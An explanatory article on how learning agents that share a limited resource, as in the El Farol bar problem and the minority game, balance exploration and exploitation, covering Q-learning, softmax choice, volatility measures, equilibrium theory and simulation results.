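# Exploration and exploitation among many learning agents that share a limited resource

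## The shared-resource game, the learning rule and how efficiency is measured

An agent that learns from its own results, whether a person or a program, can either exploit or explore each time it chooses. It exploits when it takes the action it rates highest from its experience so far. It explores when it chooses at random, or against its own ratings, and so finds out what another action yields. An agent needs to do both, because without exploring it may repeat a poor action indefinitely and never try a better one, and if it always explores it makes no use of what it has learned.

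When many agents learn at the same time and share a resource with room for only some of them, such as a car park, a radio band or a lunch room at noon, the value of an action depends on how many others take it. If too many agents choose the resource, it becomes overcrowded, and if too few do, part of it goes unused. Economists, physicists and computer scientists study this situation through a small family of games, the oldest of which is about a bar. In these games, nobody assigns places and the agents cannot confer.

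### The bar and the minority game

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) based a puzzle on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that offered Irish music on Thursday nights. Each week 100 people decide separately whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. They know only the attendance of past weeks, so each person forecasts the coming week's attendance, goes if the forecast is below 60, and otherwise stays at home.

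Past attendance can support several reasonable forecasts, and none of them is the correct one. If 35 people came last week, one person might expect the same again and go, while another, who has noticed that attendance tends to swing from one side of 50 to the other, might expect 65 and stay at home. Arthur concluded that "expectations will be forced to differ," because any forecast that everyone shares turns out to be wrong. If all 100 people expect a quiet night, they all come, and if they all expect a crowd, the bar is empty.

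Arthur gave simulated visitors assortments of simple forecasting rules, and their average attendance settled at 60 while weekly attendance kept swinging. The average is a weak test of efficiency, because a bar that alternates between 20 and 100 visitors also averages 60 but is poorly used every week.

Challet and Zhang's *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997) reduced the puzzle to what matters for those swings. In their minority game, an odd number of agents, N, choose between two sides. Everyone on the less crowded side gets a point and everyone else gets nothing. The game represents the bar if one side stands for going, the other stands for staying at home, and the capacity C is half the population. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal coordination of resources*, used 101 agents and a capacity of 50.5, as do the examples below. The agents at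 the bar win if there are 50 or fewer of them, and otherwise those at home win, so there are no ties.

Not everyone can win this game, because the winners are by definition fewer than half of the agents. At best 50 agents win and 51 lose, and at worst all 101 choose the same side and nobody wins. A single winner is hardly better. Challet and Zhang call that outcome a huge waste, since 49 more agents could have joined the winner without harming anyone. Even in the best outcome, a loser can't gain by switching sides alone, because the switch would bring the other side up to 51 and make it the losing side. The agents therefore share an interest in a nearly even split but compete to be on the smaller side.

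### What a Q-learning agent stores

Challet and Zhang's agents chose from fixed sets of strategies, whereas Zheng and colleagues had each agent learn its own policy from scratch by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that Watkins introduced in 1989.

A Q-learning agent chooses an action based on the information it has, called the state, and receives a reward after each round. In the model of Zheng and colleagues, the state is the previous round's attendance, the actions are going and staying at home, and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Each agent keeps a Q-table with one row per state and one column per action. Attendance can range from 0 to 101, so the table has 102 rows and 204 entries, all initially zero. All agents see the same attendance, so they use the same row in any given round, but each has its own values in that row.

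The state can also be the agent's own last action. The table then shrinks to two rows and four entries, and the agent has no direct information about the crowd. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, treat the choice of state as central to how well the method works, because a state can hold too little information for agents to coordinate, or more than a realistic agent could remember.

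After each round the agent revises one entry, the one for the state it was in, s, and the action it took, a. In the original form, which Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, analysed, the revision is

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × highest value in row s′)

where r is the reward and s′ is the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the newest result displaces the old estimate. At α = 0.1 the agent keeps nine tenths of the old value each time, and a single result loses half its weight after about seven further updates of the same entry. At α = 1 the agent remembers only the last thing that happened. The discount factor γ sets how much the prospects in the next state count beside the reward in hand. At γ = 0.9 a point seven rounds away is worth a little under half a point now, and no entry can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10, the value of winning in every round forever.

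Take α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the values that Zheng and colleagues used for most of their runs. Last week 48 people came, the agent's entry for going after an attendance of 48 is 0.40, and it goes. This week 50 people come, so it wins a point. In the row for 50 its entries are 0.60 for going and 0.30 for staying. The new value is

0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.60) = 0.36 + 0.154 = 0.514

If 51 people had come, the agent would have earned nothing. If the best entry in the row for 51 were also 0.60, the new value would be 0.36 + 0.054 = 0.414, slightly higher than before even though the agent lost. A losing action can gain value when the estimated future reward from the next state is high enough.

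Zheng and colleagues made one change, replacing the highest value in the next row with the average of that row, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each action. This makes little difference for an agent that rarely departs from its preference. With the temperature in the rule described next set to 0.1, the worked example gives 0.513 instead of 0.514. For an agent that chooses almost at random, it gives about 0.50.

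### Two rules for choosing

The agent uses the ε-greedy rule to choose actions from the values in its table. With a fixed probability ε it picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest value. When there are two actions, a random pick selects the higher-valued one half the time, so the agent takes the lower-valued action with probability ε/2.

The softmax rule makes the chance of each action proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is a temperature. For two actions whose values differ by a gap Δ, the chance of taking the lower-valued one works out at

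1 / (1 + exp(Δ/τ))

Only the ratio of the gap between an agent's two values to the temperature τ matters. The same τ can therefore make an agent waver constantly if its values are close together, or choose the same action almost always if they are far apart. The table gives the chance of a departure under each rule.

| Gap between the two values | Softmax, τ = 0.1 | Softmax, τ = 0.5 | Softmax, τ = 10 | ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 |
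|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 5 | practically 0 | 0.00005 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

An ε-greedy agent departs from its preferred action equally often however strong its preference is. A softmax agent explores a lot while it has no clear preference, and less as its values separate. At the start, when all its values are zero, it chooses each action with equal probability at any temperature. If its preferred action later stops producing rewards and the gap between the values closes, it starts to explore more again.

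Among 101 ε-greedy agents with ε = 0.1, an average of about five choose the action with the lower value in their tables each round, however long the game runs. Among 101 softmax agents with τ = 0.1 and a gap of 1 between each agent's two values, even one agent makes such a choice only about once in 220 rounds.

### Volatility

To judge how well a population uses the bar, Zheng and colleagues take the distance between attendance and capacity in each round, square it, average over rounds to get σ², and divide by the number of agents:

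σ²/N = average of (A(t) − C)² / N

Volatility can be judged against two reference points. The first is the coin-flip benchmark, in which every agent chooses by flipping a coin. Each agent then contributes a variance of ½ × ½ = ¼, and because the coins are independent, the contributions add up to 101/4 = 25.25. Average attendance is 50.5, exactly the capacity, so σ² is also 25.25 and the volatility is 0.25. A population with higher volatility than this would do better if its agents chose at random.

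The second is the best possible result. Attendance is a whole number and capacity is 50.5, so the distance between them is always at least one half. If attendance is always 50 or 51, the squared distance is always 0.25, and dividing by 101 gives a volatility of about 0.0025. The worst case is a bar that always has either all 101 people or nobody in it, which gives a volatility of 25.25. The volatility of coin-flipping is 101 times the best value and 1/101 of the worst.

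These ratios exaggerate the difference in how often agents win. Under coin-flipping, about 46.5 agents win per round on average, against 50 at the optimum, so the hundredfold drop in volatility produces only about 7 per cent more wins. The squared measure fits more closely when each agent's loss is proportional to the crowding. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues, 2013) uses such a payoff, in which each agent on the larger side loses the difference in size between the two sides and each agent on the smaller side gains the same amount. All the payoffs add up to minus the square of that difference, so the squared measure gives the collective loss.

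Volatility also does not depend on which agents get a place. It is 0.0025 whether the same 50 agents visit the bar every week or the 50 places rotate through the whole population.

Many authors code the two choices as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which doubles every deviation and so multiplies the volatility by four. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), for example, flipping fair coins gives a volatility of 1, so the paper's figures need to be divided by four before they are compared with those of Zheng and colleagues. The benchmark of 0.25 also assumes that capacity is half the population. In general, σ² is the variance of attendance plus the squared distance between average attendance and capacity. If Arthur's 100 people flipped fair coins, 50 would come on average, ten short of the capacity of 60, and the volatility would be (25 + 100)/100 = 1.25. If each went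 with probability 0.6 instead, it would be 0.24.

### Where the variance comes from

When average attendance matches capacity, only the variance is left to explain, and an elementary identity splits it in two. Let agent i go to the bar in a share pᵢ of all rounds. Then

variance of attendance = sum over agents of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + sum over all ordered pairs of agents of the covariance between their choices

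The first sum measures the unpredictability of individual agents. Each term is largest, at ¼, for an agent that goes half the time, and is zero for one that always or never goes. The second sum measures how the agents' attendance is correlated. It is positive when agents tend to go on the same nights and negative when some tend to go when others stay away.

A crowd can therefore become efficient in either of two ways. The first is for individuals to become predictable. If 50 agents always go, 50 never go, and the last one flips a coin, the only variance left is that last agent's ¼, and the volatility is 0.0025, the minimum. The agents don't need to react to each other. But the departures described above now directly raise the volatility. If the 100 settled agents follow an ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1 and depart independently of each other, the volatility cannot fall below about 0.05.

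On the second route individuals stay as unpredictable as coins, and their choices become negatively correlated. If every agent goes half the time and the average correlation between pairs is ρ, the identity reduces to

volatility = ¼ × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Chong and colleagues derive the same relation on their own scale, without the factor of ¼. The variance would disappear at ρ = −1/(N − 1), which is −0.01 for 101 agents, but an odd number of agents can only come close because attendance cannot equal 50.5. The lowest correlation they can reach is −1/N, which gives a volatility of 0.0025. A correlation of −0.01 is far too weak to notice in any pair of agents, yet over the 10,100 ordered pairs it cancels nearly all the randomness of the individuals. At a correlation of +0.01 the volatility is 0.5, twice the coin-flip benchmark, so agents that look independent can still crowd the bar badly.

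Predictability here means a steady habit over the whole run. If every agent goes after a quiet night and stays at home after a crowded one, an observer who knew last week's attendance could forecast each agent perfectly. But each agent goes only half the time, so none is predictable in this sense. Because they all go together, the volatility is the worst possible, 25.25. Learning which action to take in each state helps the group only if different agents learn different things.

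### Learning among other learners

A single learner explores to find out what each action is worth. Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning finds the true value of every action if the agent keeps trying each action in each state indefinitely, the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule, and the average reward and the chances of moving to each next state depend only on the current state and action. The last condition makes old trials good evidence about the future. It fails when the other 100 agents are learning too, because the reward for going to the bar after an attendance of 50 depends on what they do in that state, and they keep changing it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can then change while its own behaviour stays fixed. The proof no longer applies, although according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*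 (2019) such independent learners can still perform acceptably in practice. The other agents' exploration also makes each agent's rewards noisier. *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the chance that at least one of n ε-greedy agents makes a random pick in a given round as 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 100 others with ε of only 0.01. When the agents are almost evenly split, one such pick can reverse the result for nearly everybody. Suppose 50 agents are going to the bar and would win, but one of the 51 at home explores by going too. Attendance becomes 51, so the original 50 each lose the point they would have won, the 50 still at home each gain one, and the explorer gets nothing, as it would have at home, and all 101 agents update their tables on this outcome.

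## What mathematical analysis predicts about random choice in a crowd

When a crowd is almost evenly split, one exploring agent can turn 50 winners into losers. How strongly the agents react to their wins and losses determines how often this happens and whether the crowd gets close to an even split. Short calculations predict both for simple learners. For some more general learners, mathematicians have proved what the long-run outcome of learning is.

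### The equilibria of the minority game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Every split of 101 agents into 50 and 51 is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent on either side loses if it alone switches. No other split is an equilibrium, because if the smaller side has 49 or fewer agents, any agent on the larger side can win by switching.

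These equilibria differ only in which agents are on which side. *Minority Games With Applications to Distributed Decision Making and Control* (2016) gives their number as the number of ways to pick (N − 1)/2 agents plus the number of ways to pick (N + 1)/2. For 101 agents, that comes to about 4 × 10²⁹. All of them have the minimum volatility, so they are equally efficient, but the agents have to reach the same one without conferring.

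Agents can also randomise. Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, worked out all the equilibria in which some do, for games where a side's payoff falls as more agents choose it. In one kind, 50 agents always go, 50 never go, and the last agent can go with any probability, since it ends up on the larger side either way. When several agents randomise, they must all use the same probability. If the rest are split equally between permanent goers and permanent stayers, that probability is one half, and the volatility is a quarter of the share of agents who randomise. With 25 permanent goers, 25 permanent stayers and 51 agents flipping coins, it is about 0.13. *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets* likewise reports that the equilibrium is more efficient when more pairs of agents make fixed, opposite choices.

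At the other extreme, every agent flips a coin. According to *The minority game* (2007), this is the only equilibrium in which all agents behave alike. No agent can do better by departing from it alone. The coin-flip benchmark is therefore also the natural prediction for agents who reason identically from identical positions.

To get from there to a 50/51 split, identical agents need something that makes them act differently. Kets and Voorneveld show what happens without it when agents only exploit, each remembering just the last round and picking the best reply to it. After a night with 60 people at the bar, they all stay at home, and from then on attendance alternates between 101 and zero, the worst case for volatility.

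Kets and Voorneveld next give the agents two rounds of memory and a habit of repeating their last choice unless the other one looks better. One agent may now expect the others to repeat what they did last week, while another expects them to repeat what they did the week before. These agents choose differently, and the crowd ends in a 50/51 split with probability one. The proof shows only that the agents always have some chance of eventually reaching such a split, so 101 agents could take a very long time to get there.

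### Losers who switch with a fixed probability

Random switching can separate the agents more directly. In *A New Stochastic Strategy for the Minority Game* (Reents, Metzler and Kinzel, 2000), every winner repeats its choice and every loser switches sides with probability p. An agent needs to know only whether it won. It does not estimate the value of each side, so this is not exploration in the strict sense, but p has a similar effect because it sets how likely a losing agent is to try the other side.

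Suppose the larger side has N/2 + d agents. They all lose, and on average p(N/2 + d) of them switch. If p is large, so many cross over that the other side becomes the larger one. The swing is steady when the new majority is as big as the old one, which takes 2d switchers:

p(N/2 + d) = 2d, so d = pN / (2(2 − p))

With 101 agents and p = 0.5, d is about 17, and attendance alternates between roughly 67 and 34. Squaring the swing and dividing by 101 gives a volatility of 2.8. Reents and colleagues derive the same swing, as a fraction of N, and add the random scatter in the number of switchers. On the scale used here, their result is

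volatility = (Np² + 4(1 − p)) / (4(2 − p)²)

which gives 3.0 for this example, twelve times the coin-flip benchmark. Since (2 − p)² equals p² + 4(1 − p), the formula never gives a value below 0.25. A crowd that swings in this way always does worse than one that flips coins.

The formula fails when p is so small that the swing disappears into the scatter. For small p, d is close to pN/4, so it stays at about one agent or less, however large the crowd, if p shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Reents and colleagues write p = 2x/N, where x is roughly the number of losers who switch in a round, and find

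volatility = (1 + 4x + 4x²/3) / (4N)

For 101 agents, this formula gives 0.016 at x = 1, a sixteenth of the benchmark, and the value approaches the minimum of 0.0025 as x goes to zero. The table uses this formula for the first three rows and the earlier one for the last two.

| p | Losers who switch in a typical round | Volatility for 101 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.008 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.016 |
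| 0.1 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 101 | 25.25 |

The rule does better than coin-flipping up to about p = 0.14. According to Reents and colleagues, attendances change from a single cluster to two alternating ones when p is of order 1/√N, which is 0.1 here. If p stays fixed while the crowd grows, the volatility rises in proportion to N, so a switching probability that works well for ten people can work very badly for a thousand.

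If one agent switches per round, a crowd that starts from coin flips and is about five agents off balance needs about five rounds to settle. Chakraborti and colleagues give the settling time as of order log N when pN is near 1. That looks too short for large crowds. With 10,001 agents, log N is about nine, but the usual starting imbalance is about 50, which one switch per round cannot remove in nine rounds.

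Agents with more information can be both fast and accurate. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a rule by Dhar and others in which each loser switches with probability (D − 1)/(N + D), where N is the number of agents and D is the difference in size between the two sides. If 61 agents are at the bar and 40 at home, D is 21 and the probability is 20/122, so on average ten of the 61 leave and the split becomes 51 to 50. The time to settle grows only as log log N. The agents must know the population size and the exact attendance. The crowd still settles if everyone switches with a somewhat higher probability than the rule prescribes, and goes into permanent large swings only if that probability is more than twice the prescribed one.

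Once Dhar's rule has produced a 51 to 50 split, nobody moves again, and the same 50 agents win forever. In a related model, Biswas, Ghosh and colleagues (2011), in *Continuous transition of social efficiencies in the stochastic strategy minority game*, avoided this by adding a single agent that always chooses at random. The crowd remained fully efficient, and the winning side changed every two days on average. *Neural Networks, Game Theory and Time Series Generation* reports that the slow version of lose-and-switch also still works when some players use other strategies.

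### Two agents with softmax choice

Lose-and-switch agents remember only their last choice and its result. Agents that keep a value for each option can develop lasting preferences, and two agents are enough to show how exploration interferes with this. Each agent chooses between going to the bar and staying at home, and gets 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Both use the softmax rule with temperature τ, and their values equal the expected immediate payoffs, with no future rewards and no sampling error.

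Let z be the first agent's probability of going minus its probability of staying, and let w be the same difference for the second agent. Going pays the first agent 1 whenever the second stays, so its value for going exceeds its value for staying by −w. The softmax rule turns a gap Δ between two values into a difference of tanh(Δ/2τ) between two probabilities, where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Therefore

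z = tanh(−w/2τ) and w = tanh(−z/2τ)

Both equations hold only if w = −z, which means that one agent favours the bar exactly as much as the other favours home. What remains is

z = tanh(z/2τ)

One solution is z = 0, where both agents choose each option with equal probability. The right-hand side is close to z/(2τ) near zero and flattens further out, so it can equal z at another point only if 1/(2τ) is greater than 1, which means τ is below 0.5. This threshold arises because a slight preference in one agent gives the other an opposite preference 1/(2τ) times as strong, which then acts back on the first agent, multiplied by the same factor. Below the threshold, slight preferences grow until the agents have sorted, and above it they die out.

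The agents choose differently with probability (1 + z²)/2. At τ = 0.25, z is 0.957 and they choose differently about 96 per cent of the time. This falls to 75 per cent at τ = 0.4 and 64 per cent at τ = 0.45. At τ = 0.5 and above it is 50 per cent, because the agents' own random choices keep them from learning anything about each other.

The threshold is 0.5 when a win is worth 1, and would be 5 if a win were worth 10. It also falls as the number of agents grows, because each agent's choice matters less to the others. With two agents, the other's choice always decides whether an agent wins. In the minority game, any one other agent's choice is decisive half the time with three agents and about 8 per cent of the time with 101 coin-flippers. Repeating the calculation for these larger games shows that coin-flipping becomes unstable when τ is less than half this chance, which is 0.25 for three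 agents and 0.04 for 101. A crowd that has already sorted can stay sorted at somewhat higher temperatures, because it is nearly tied in every round and each choice is therefore more likely to decide whether another agent wins.

### Proofs that learners sort

These calculations locate the possible resting points. To show that learners reach them, mathematicians use the fact that crowding games have a potential, a single quantity for the whole group. Whenever one agent switches, the potential changes by exactly what that agent gains. When payoffs are proportional to the crowding, the potential is minus half the squared difference in size between the two sides, so an agent that gains by switching also makes the sides more equal.

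Kets and Voorneveld apply this to the replicator dynamic, an equation from evolutionary biology in which an action becomes more likely in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the agent's average. The equation does not include exploration. They prove that the potential rises until the agents' choice probabilities stop changing, and that the only stable resting points are the equilibria in which at most one agent randomises. Agents that all start exactly alike can keep choosing at random with equal probability, but any difference between them, however small, will grow.

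Whitehead (2008), in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, proved a similar result for agents in the El Farol problem that learn only from payoffs they have received. Each agent has, in effect, an urn of green balls for going and red balls for staying. It draws a ball, acts on its colour, and returns it with new balls of the same colour, their number proportional to the payoff. An uncrowded night at the bar gives a higher payoff than an evening at home, which gives a higher payoff than a crowded night, and all three payoffs are positive. Whitehead proved that, with probability one, the agents divide into a group that always goes and exactly fills the bar, and a group that never goes.

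Two feedback loops drive the sorting. Agents who go often tend to have good nights and go more, while those who go rarely tend to be disappointed and go less. Each urn always holds both colours, so the agents keep exploring, but they do so less and less as one colour takes over. Each new payoff also shifts the odds less as an urn fills, so learning comes to follow a smooth equation much like the replicator dynamic. The potential rules out endless cycles, and the randomness of the draws keeps the agents from settling at an unstable equilibrium.

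Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, obtained this result earlier for games in which staying out gives a fixed payoff and the payoff from entering falls with each additional entrant. They also analyzed agents who use a softmax rule and consider the payoff the other action would have given. These agents never stop exploring, but if the temperature is low enough, they too settle close to a sorted equilibrium, where each agent strongly prefers one action and occasionally takes the other.

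Duffy and Hopkins's theorems exclude whole-number capacities, because then an agent can be indifferent between entering and staying out, and the equilibria form a continuous range instead of isolated points. The minority game has the same feature, since switching sides would leave any one of the 51 losers no better or worse off. The sorting theorems for a bar with a fixed payoff at home therefore do not automatically apply to the minority game, which most of the simulations use.

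These theorems also concern the long run. The unstable equilibria attract agents from some directions and repel them in others, and Duffy and Hopkins note that a group can first move towards one and then take considerable time to leave. A crowd that still appears to be choosing at random after 100 rounds may therefore sort itself later.

### Overshooting

All the arguments from a potential assume that agents adjust in small steps. Chakraborti and colleagues analyse a model in which they may not. Every agent starts with the same score for going, U, and after each round lowers it by the surplus of people at the bar over people at home, as a share of the population. The probability of going minus the probability of staying is tanh(ΓU), where Γ sets how strongly agents react to their scores, much like the inverse of a temperature. In a large crowd the score then changes from round to round as

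new U = U − tanh(ΓU)

If Γ is below 2, any imbalance dies away and the agents behave as if they were flipping coins. If Γ is above 2, each correction overshoots. At Γ = 4, attendance at the bar ends up alternating between about 98 and 2 per cent of the agents, which gives a volatility of about 23 for 101 agents. Delayed information can cause similar swings, as it does in network routing.

More exploration helps these agents by weakening their reaction, but it can only bring them back to the coin-flip benchmark. Chakraborti and colleagues report that when agents' starting scores vary more, volatility is lower and the crowd can tolerate a stronger reaction. An agent's own presence makes whichever side it chooses slightly more crowded, so its choice always looks a little worse than the alternative. If a small change to the scoring corrects for even part of this effect, each agent gets a slight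 push towards repeating its last choice, and the crowd settles into a 50/51 split.

Other learning rules can behave more erratically. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) cites work by Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras on limit cycles and chaos in congestion games, the family that includes the bar and the minority game, when learners keep their step size constant. In chaotic learning, the sequence of choices never repeats, and the smallest difference at the start leads to a different course. The convergence theorems still hold, but they concern steps that shrink or are infinitely small, so a potential alone does not guarantee that agents that learn fast will avoid cycles or chaos.

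### Raising and lowering exploration

Leonardos and Piliouras study smooth Q-learning, the limit in which softmax learners take infinitely small steps and learn from expected payoffs. They prove that in any game with a potential, learning converges to quantal response equilibria, even when the agents have different temperatures. In such an equilibrium, as in the solutions of the two-agent game above, every agent's choice probabilities are the softmax of the expected payoffs that these same probabilities produce. Smooth Q-learning increases the sum of the potential and a bonus for randomness, which is weighted by the temperature. This sum can have many local maxima when the temperature is low, but it has only one when the temperature is high, near the point where everyone chooses at random.

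If the temperature rises slowly, a peak can vanish, and agents at that peak then move abruptly to another. Lowering the temperature again may not bring them back. Leonardos and Piliouras illustrate this with the Stag Hunt, a game in which two agents each get 3 if both choose the first action and 1.5 if both choose the second. If only one chooses the first action, that agent gets nothing and the other gets 2. The agents begin near the better outcome. As they explore more, the second action becomes the safer choice against an unpredictable partner, and both switch to it. They stay there when exploration returns to zero, each getting 1.5 instead of 3. In another game of the same type, where the safer outcome is also the better one, the same rise and fall in exploration leaves both agents better off.

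Leonardos and Piliouras prove that the gain or loss can be arbitrarily large, depending on the game, even if only one agent explores. They prove the details of the jumps for two agents who each have two actions and want to match each other. Renaming one agent's actions turns a matching game into an avoiding game, so the analysis also applies to two agents who share a bar, but nobody has shown that a crowd of 101 behaves the same way. They also simulated a two-agent game with ten actions and random payoffs, starting the learners near each of the hundred pairs of actions. The learners first settled at different local optima, but after exploration was raised and then gradually reduced, they reached the best one from every starting point.

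### How much exploration guarantees convergence

A designer might prefer a crowd whose behaviour does not depend on its history. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics*, proved that enough exploration achieves this in any game, with or without a potential. Smooth Q-learning converges to a single equilibrium from every starting point if each agent's temperature is above

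δ(N − 1)

where δ is the most that one other agent can change the payoff of an action by switching. In the minority game one agent can turn a win into a loss, so δ is 1, and 101 agents need a temperature above 100. The gap between the expected payoffs is at most 1, so at that temperature an agent takes the worse action at least 49.7 per cent of the time.

The guaranteed outcome is coin-flipping, and no better outcome could be the same for every crowd, because the minority game treats all agents alike. If particular agents went and others stayed in one equilibrium, swapping a goer with a stayer would give a second equilibrium. A guarantee that every crowd ends in the same state therefore rules out any crowd sorting itself into agents who go and agents who stay.

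The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For two agents it requires a temperature above 1, although 0.5 is enough. For 101 agents it requires 100, although coin-flipping is already stable above 0.04. Hussain and colleagues also give a condition under which agents who never settle earn more in total than they would at the equilibrium. In their example games, payoffs fell as exploration pushed the agents towards equilibrium.

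Later work tries to remove the dependence on N. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that interact only with their neighbours in a network. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) shows that the exploration required in this setting depends on the structure of the network, not on the total number of agents. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) studies random networks. These results are little help with a single bar, where every agent interacts with every other.

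*Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2025) estimates the critical amount of exploration for games with random payoffs and very many actions. This amount rises with the number of players and with how closely their interests agree. Below that amount, players with shared interests settle in one of several equilibria, while those with opposed interests behave chaotically. Bar-goers have partly opposed interests, but their game has a potential, which games with random payoffs generally lack. Smooth learners in the bar therefore settle even with little exploration.

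### What the proofs leave out

Smooth Q-learning uses expected payoffs, whereas a real Q-learner sees one result at a time. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, it keeps reacting to chance results indefinitely, and in a bar an unexpected turnout affects everybody's values at once. Chakraborti and colleagues show that in minority games this shared noise can correlate the agents' scores and build up large fluctuations, which the theory for infinitely many agents does not capture. Whitehead's theorem covers finite crowds and noisy payoffs, but only because each new result counts for less as the urns fill up. No such theorem covers a fixed learning rate, under which noise might eventually move a sorted crowd from one arrangement to another.

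The theorems also cover only agents with a single state, whereas an agent that sees last week's attendance has a table with 102 rows. A crowd with such tables could be efficient without any permanent goers if it divided evenly in every row, with different agents going in each. For lose-and-switch, Reents and colleagues point out that agents with a table of past outcomes, who change the entry they have just used with probability p after a loss, do exactly as well on average as agents without one.

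Physicists have exactly solved one model with many states, the original minority game, in which each agent has two fixed, randomly drawn tables of actions and learns which to follow. Chakraborti and colleagues explain that volatility in this game depends on the ratio of states to agents. It is lowest when the ratio is about 0.4, or some 40 states for 101 agents. With far fewer states the agents herd, and with far more they do no better than if they chose their actions by coin flip. Choosing randomly between the tables reduces herding when there are few states but doesn't affect the final volatility when there are many. Q-learners build their own tables instead of choosing between given ones, so their volatility may be lowest at a different ratio, and randomness may raise it even when there are many states.

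## Simulations in which agents see the last attendance

No theorem covers a crowd of Q-learners who know last week's attendance, learn at a fixed rate and never stop exploring. Zheng, Cai and colleagues simulated such a crowd over a wide range of temperatures in *Optimal coordination in Minority Game* (2023). A revised version, *Optimal coordination of resources*, appeared in *Physical Review E* in 2025.

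The simulations use the same game, tables and softmax rule as the earlier examples, with 101 agents and a capacity of 50.5. All agents have a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and the same temperature. Every value starts at zero, so the agents begin without preferences, and only chance can make them differ. Zheng and colleagues ran the game 100 times at each temperature. In each run, they let 50,000 rounds pass and then measured the volatility over the next 5,000.

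### Volatility at each temperature

| Temperature τ | Volatility | What the crowd does |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | About 0.25 on average | About 30 per cent of runs reach the optimum; the rest repeat inefficient cycles |
| Rising to 0.012 | Falls towards 0.0025 | More and more runs reach the optimum |
| 0.012 to 0.24 | About 0.0025, the minimum | Attendance is always 50 or 51 |
| 0.24 to about 5 | Rises, exceeds 0.25, then falls back | Attendance comes to vary more than under coin-flipping |
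| Above about 5 | About 0.25 | Agents choose almost at random |

The highest temperature in the efficient range is 20 times the lowest, so the agents do not need a finely tuned amount of exploration.

Volatility is about 0.25 at both ends of the table, but for different reasons. Above τ = 5, every run resembles agents choosing by coin flip. Near τ = 0, the average combines two kinds of run. If 30 per cent of runs have a volatility of 0.0025, the other 70 per cent must average about 0.36 for the overall figure to be 0.25. Attendance in those runs is typically six people away from capacity, which is worse than if the agents flipped coins.

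Temperature also affects how long the crowd takes to settle. Zheng and colleagues ran 300 simulations at each temperature in the efficient range and found that the average time was shortest at about τ = 0.034. In an example run at τ = 0.1, the efficient pattern formed over the first 800 rounds, or 15 years at one evening a week. By comparison, lose-and-switch agents get close to an even split in about five rounds if about one of them switches per round.

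### Cycles among agents that hardly explore

At τ = 0.00001, an agent can form a habit after a single win. The win raises the value of the winning action from 0 to 0.1, which is ten thousand times the temperature, so the agent practically never chooses the other action in that state. A loss can have the same effect. Suppose an agent goes to the bar after an attendance of 45 and loses, but the new attendance is one after which it has won before, so its expected value there is 0.1. The update then raises the value of going by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. This is still 900 times the temperature, so the agent will keep going to the bar after an attendance of 45, even though it has lost every time it did so.

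Once all agents have such habits, each attendance determines the next one. Only 102 attendances are possible, so one must eventually recur, and from then on the crowd repeats the same sequence. Zheng and colleagues show a run that ended in a cycle of six rounds.

Cycles of more than two rounds can't be fully efficient. Each attendance always leads to the same next attendance, so a repeated attendance would start the cycle again. At most two rounds in a cycle can therefore have 50 or 51 people at the bar. The best six-round cycle, which passes through all the attendances from 48 to 53, has a volatility of 0.029, nearly twelve times the minimum.

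Many cycles eventually break up. An agent that never wins during a cycle gets no new rewards, so its values shrink. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a decay by the factor 1 − α, or 0.9, at each visit to a state. Under their update rule, that is exact only if the next state is worth nothing to the agent. If the agent has the same value Q in every state of the cycle, the new value is 0.9Q + 0.1 × 0.9Q = 0.99Q, and the value takes about 70 visits to halve instead of about seven. Once the agent's two values are almost equal, it starts to choose at random, which changes attendance and ends the cycle. At τ = 0.00001, a gap of 0.1 between the two values takes about 900 visits to shrink that far, so a cycle of a few rounds can repeat for thousands of rounds. In the example run, cycles broke up after about 1,800 and 3,650 rounds.

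A cycle can last indefinitely if every agent wins at least once in it. A two-round cycle is too short for this, because each round has at most 50 winners and there are 101 agents. Even when attendance strictly alternates between 50 and 51, at least one agent never wins. If exactly one agent never wins, its habits fade until it chooses at random, and the crowd reaches the optimum. Some runs may reach it this way with almost no exploration.

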